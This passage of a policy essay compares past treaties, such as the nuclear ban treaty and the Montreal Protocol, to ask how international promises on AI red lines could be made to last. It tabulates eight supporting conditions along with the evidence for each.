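Governments can move much faster if they give up on consensus. In 2016 the UN General Assembly voted by 113 to 35 to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. Negotiators finished the text in two sessions between March and July 2017, and the treaty came into force in January 2021. But no country with nuclear weapons took part, and none has joined, so the treaty has not required anyone to dismantle a weapon. It may still strengthen the taboo against nuclear weapons, as its supporters hope.

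Supporters of AI red lines could face the same choice. A majority of UN members could probably agree on a prohibition within a year or two, while consensus with the United States and China might take much longer and produce something weaker. Governments partly avoided this choice in the Montreal Protocol by starting with modest cuts that the main producers accepted, then tightening them.

### Conditions for a promise that lasts

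The evidence supports eight conditions, some much better than others.

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking the promise or staying outside costs something | Montreal Protocol, ship pollution treaty, Hoffman review | Several cases and a statistical review |
| The countries that matter most take part and gain something | Montreal Protocol, Russian uranium sales; the nuclear weapons ban as the opposite case | Three cases |
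| Somebody owns the promise and has to report on it by a set date | Nuclear gift baskets; the lapsed Seoul plan for risk thresholds as the opposite case | Two cases |
| A legal text provides for a review | Montreal Protocol, amended nuclear convention | Two cases |
| Governments can tighten limits without a new treaty | Montreal Protocol | Single case |
| Rich countries help poorer ones pay | Montreal Protocol | Single case |
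| Countries outside the original group have a say before they inherit the work | Nuclear summits, where they did not | Single case, and Holgate partly disagrees |
| The promise leads to something that is hard to reverse | Nuclear summits' uranium removals | Single case |

Even the better-supported conditions rest on few examples, and people tend to study famous treaties more than forgotten ones. A feature of the Montreal Protocol may also appear in agreements that failed. Climate treaties, for instance, have had regular scientific reports and funds for poorer countries, yet emissions kept rising. This suggests that reports and funds aren't enough without penalties or a cheap substitute for what governments want to restrict.

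Some of the conditions conflict. A penalty makes a promise more likely to last but gives the most important countries a reason not to join. The United States would be unlikely to accept penalties for its AI companies today, so a host may have to start with benefits, such as access to other countries' incident reports, and leave penalties for later. Inviting more countries to help write the rules should make the rules easier to hand over but could weaken them.

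A summit's host can meet the third condition without a treaty or anyone's permission by refusing to announce a promise until a named official has agreed to report on it at the next summit.

The last condition is harder to apply to AI, because a company that shuts down a dangerous model can train another. The nearest equivalents are probably laws and published tools. A government that has made incident reporting compulsory would have to repeal the law to end the requirement, and a safety institute that has released its tests can't take them back. A host could ask each government to complete one such step before the summit, as Mexico and Ukraine did with their uranium in 2012.
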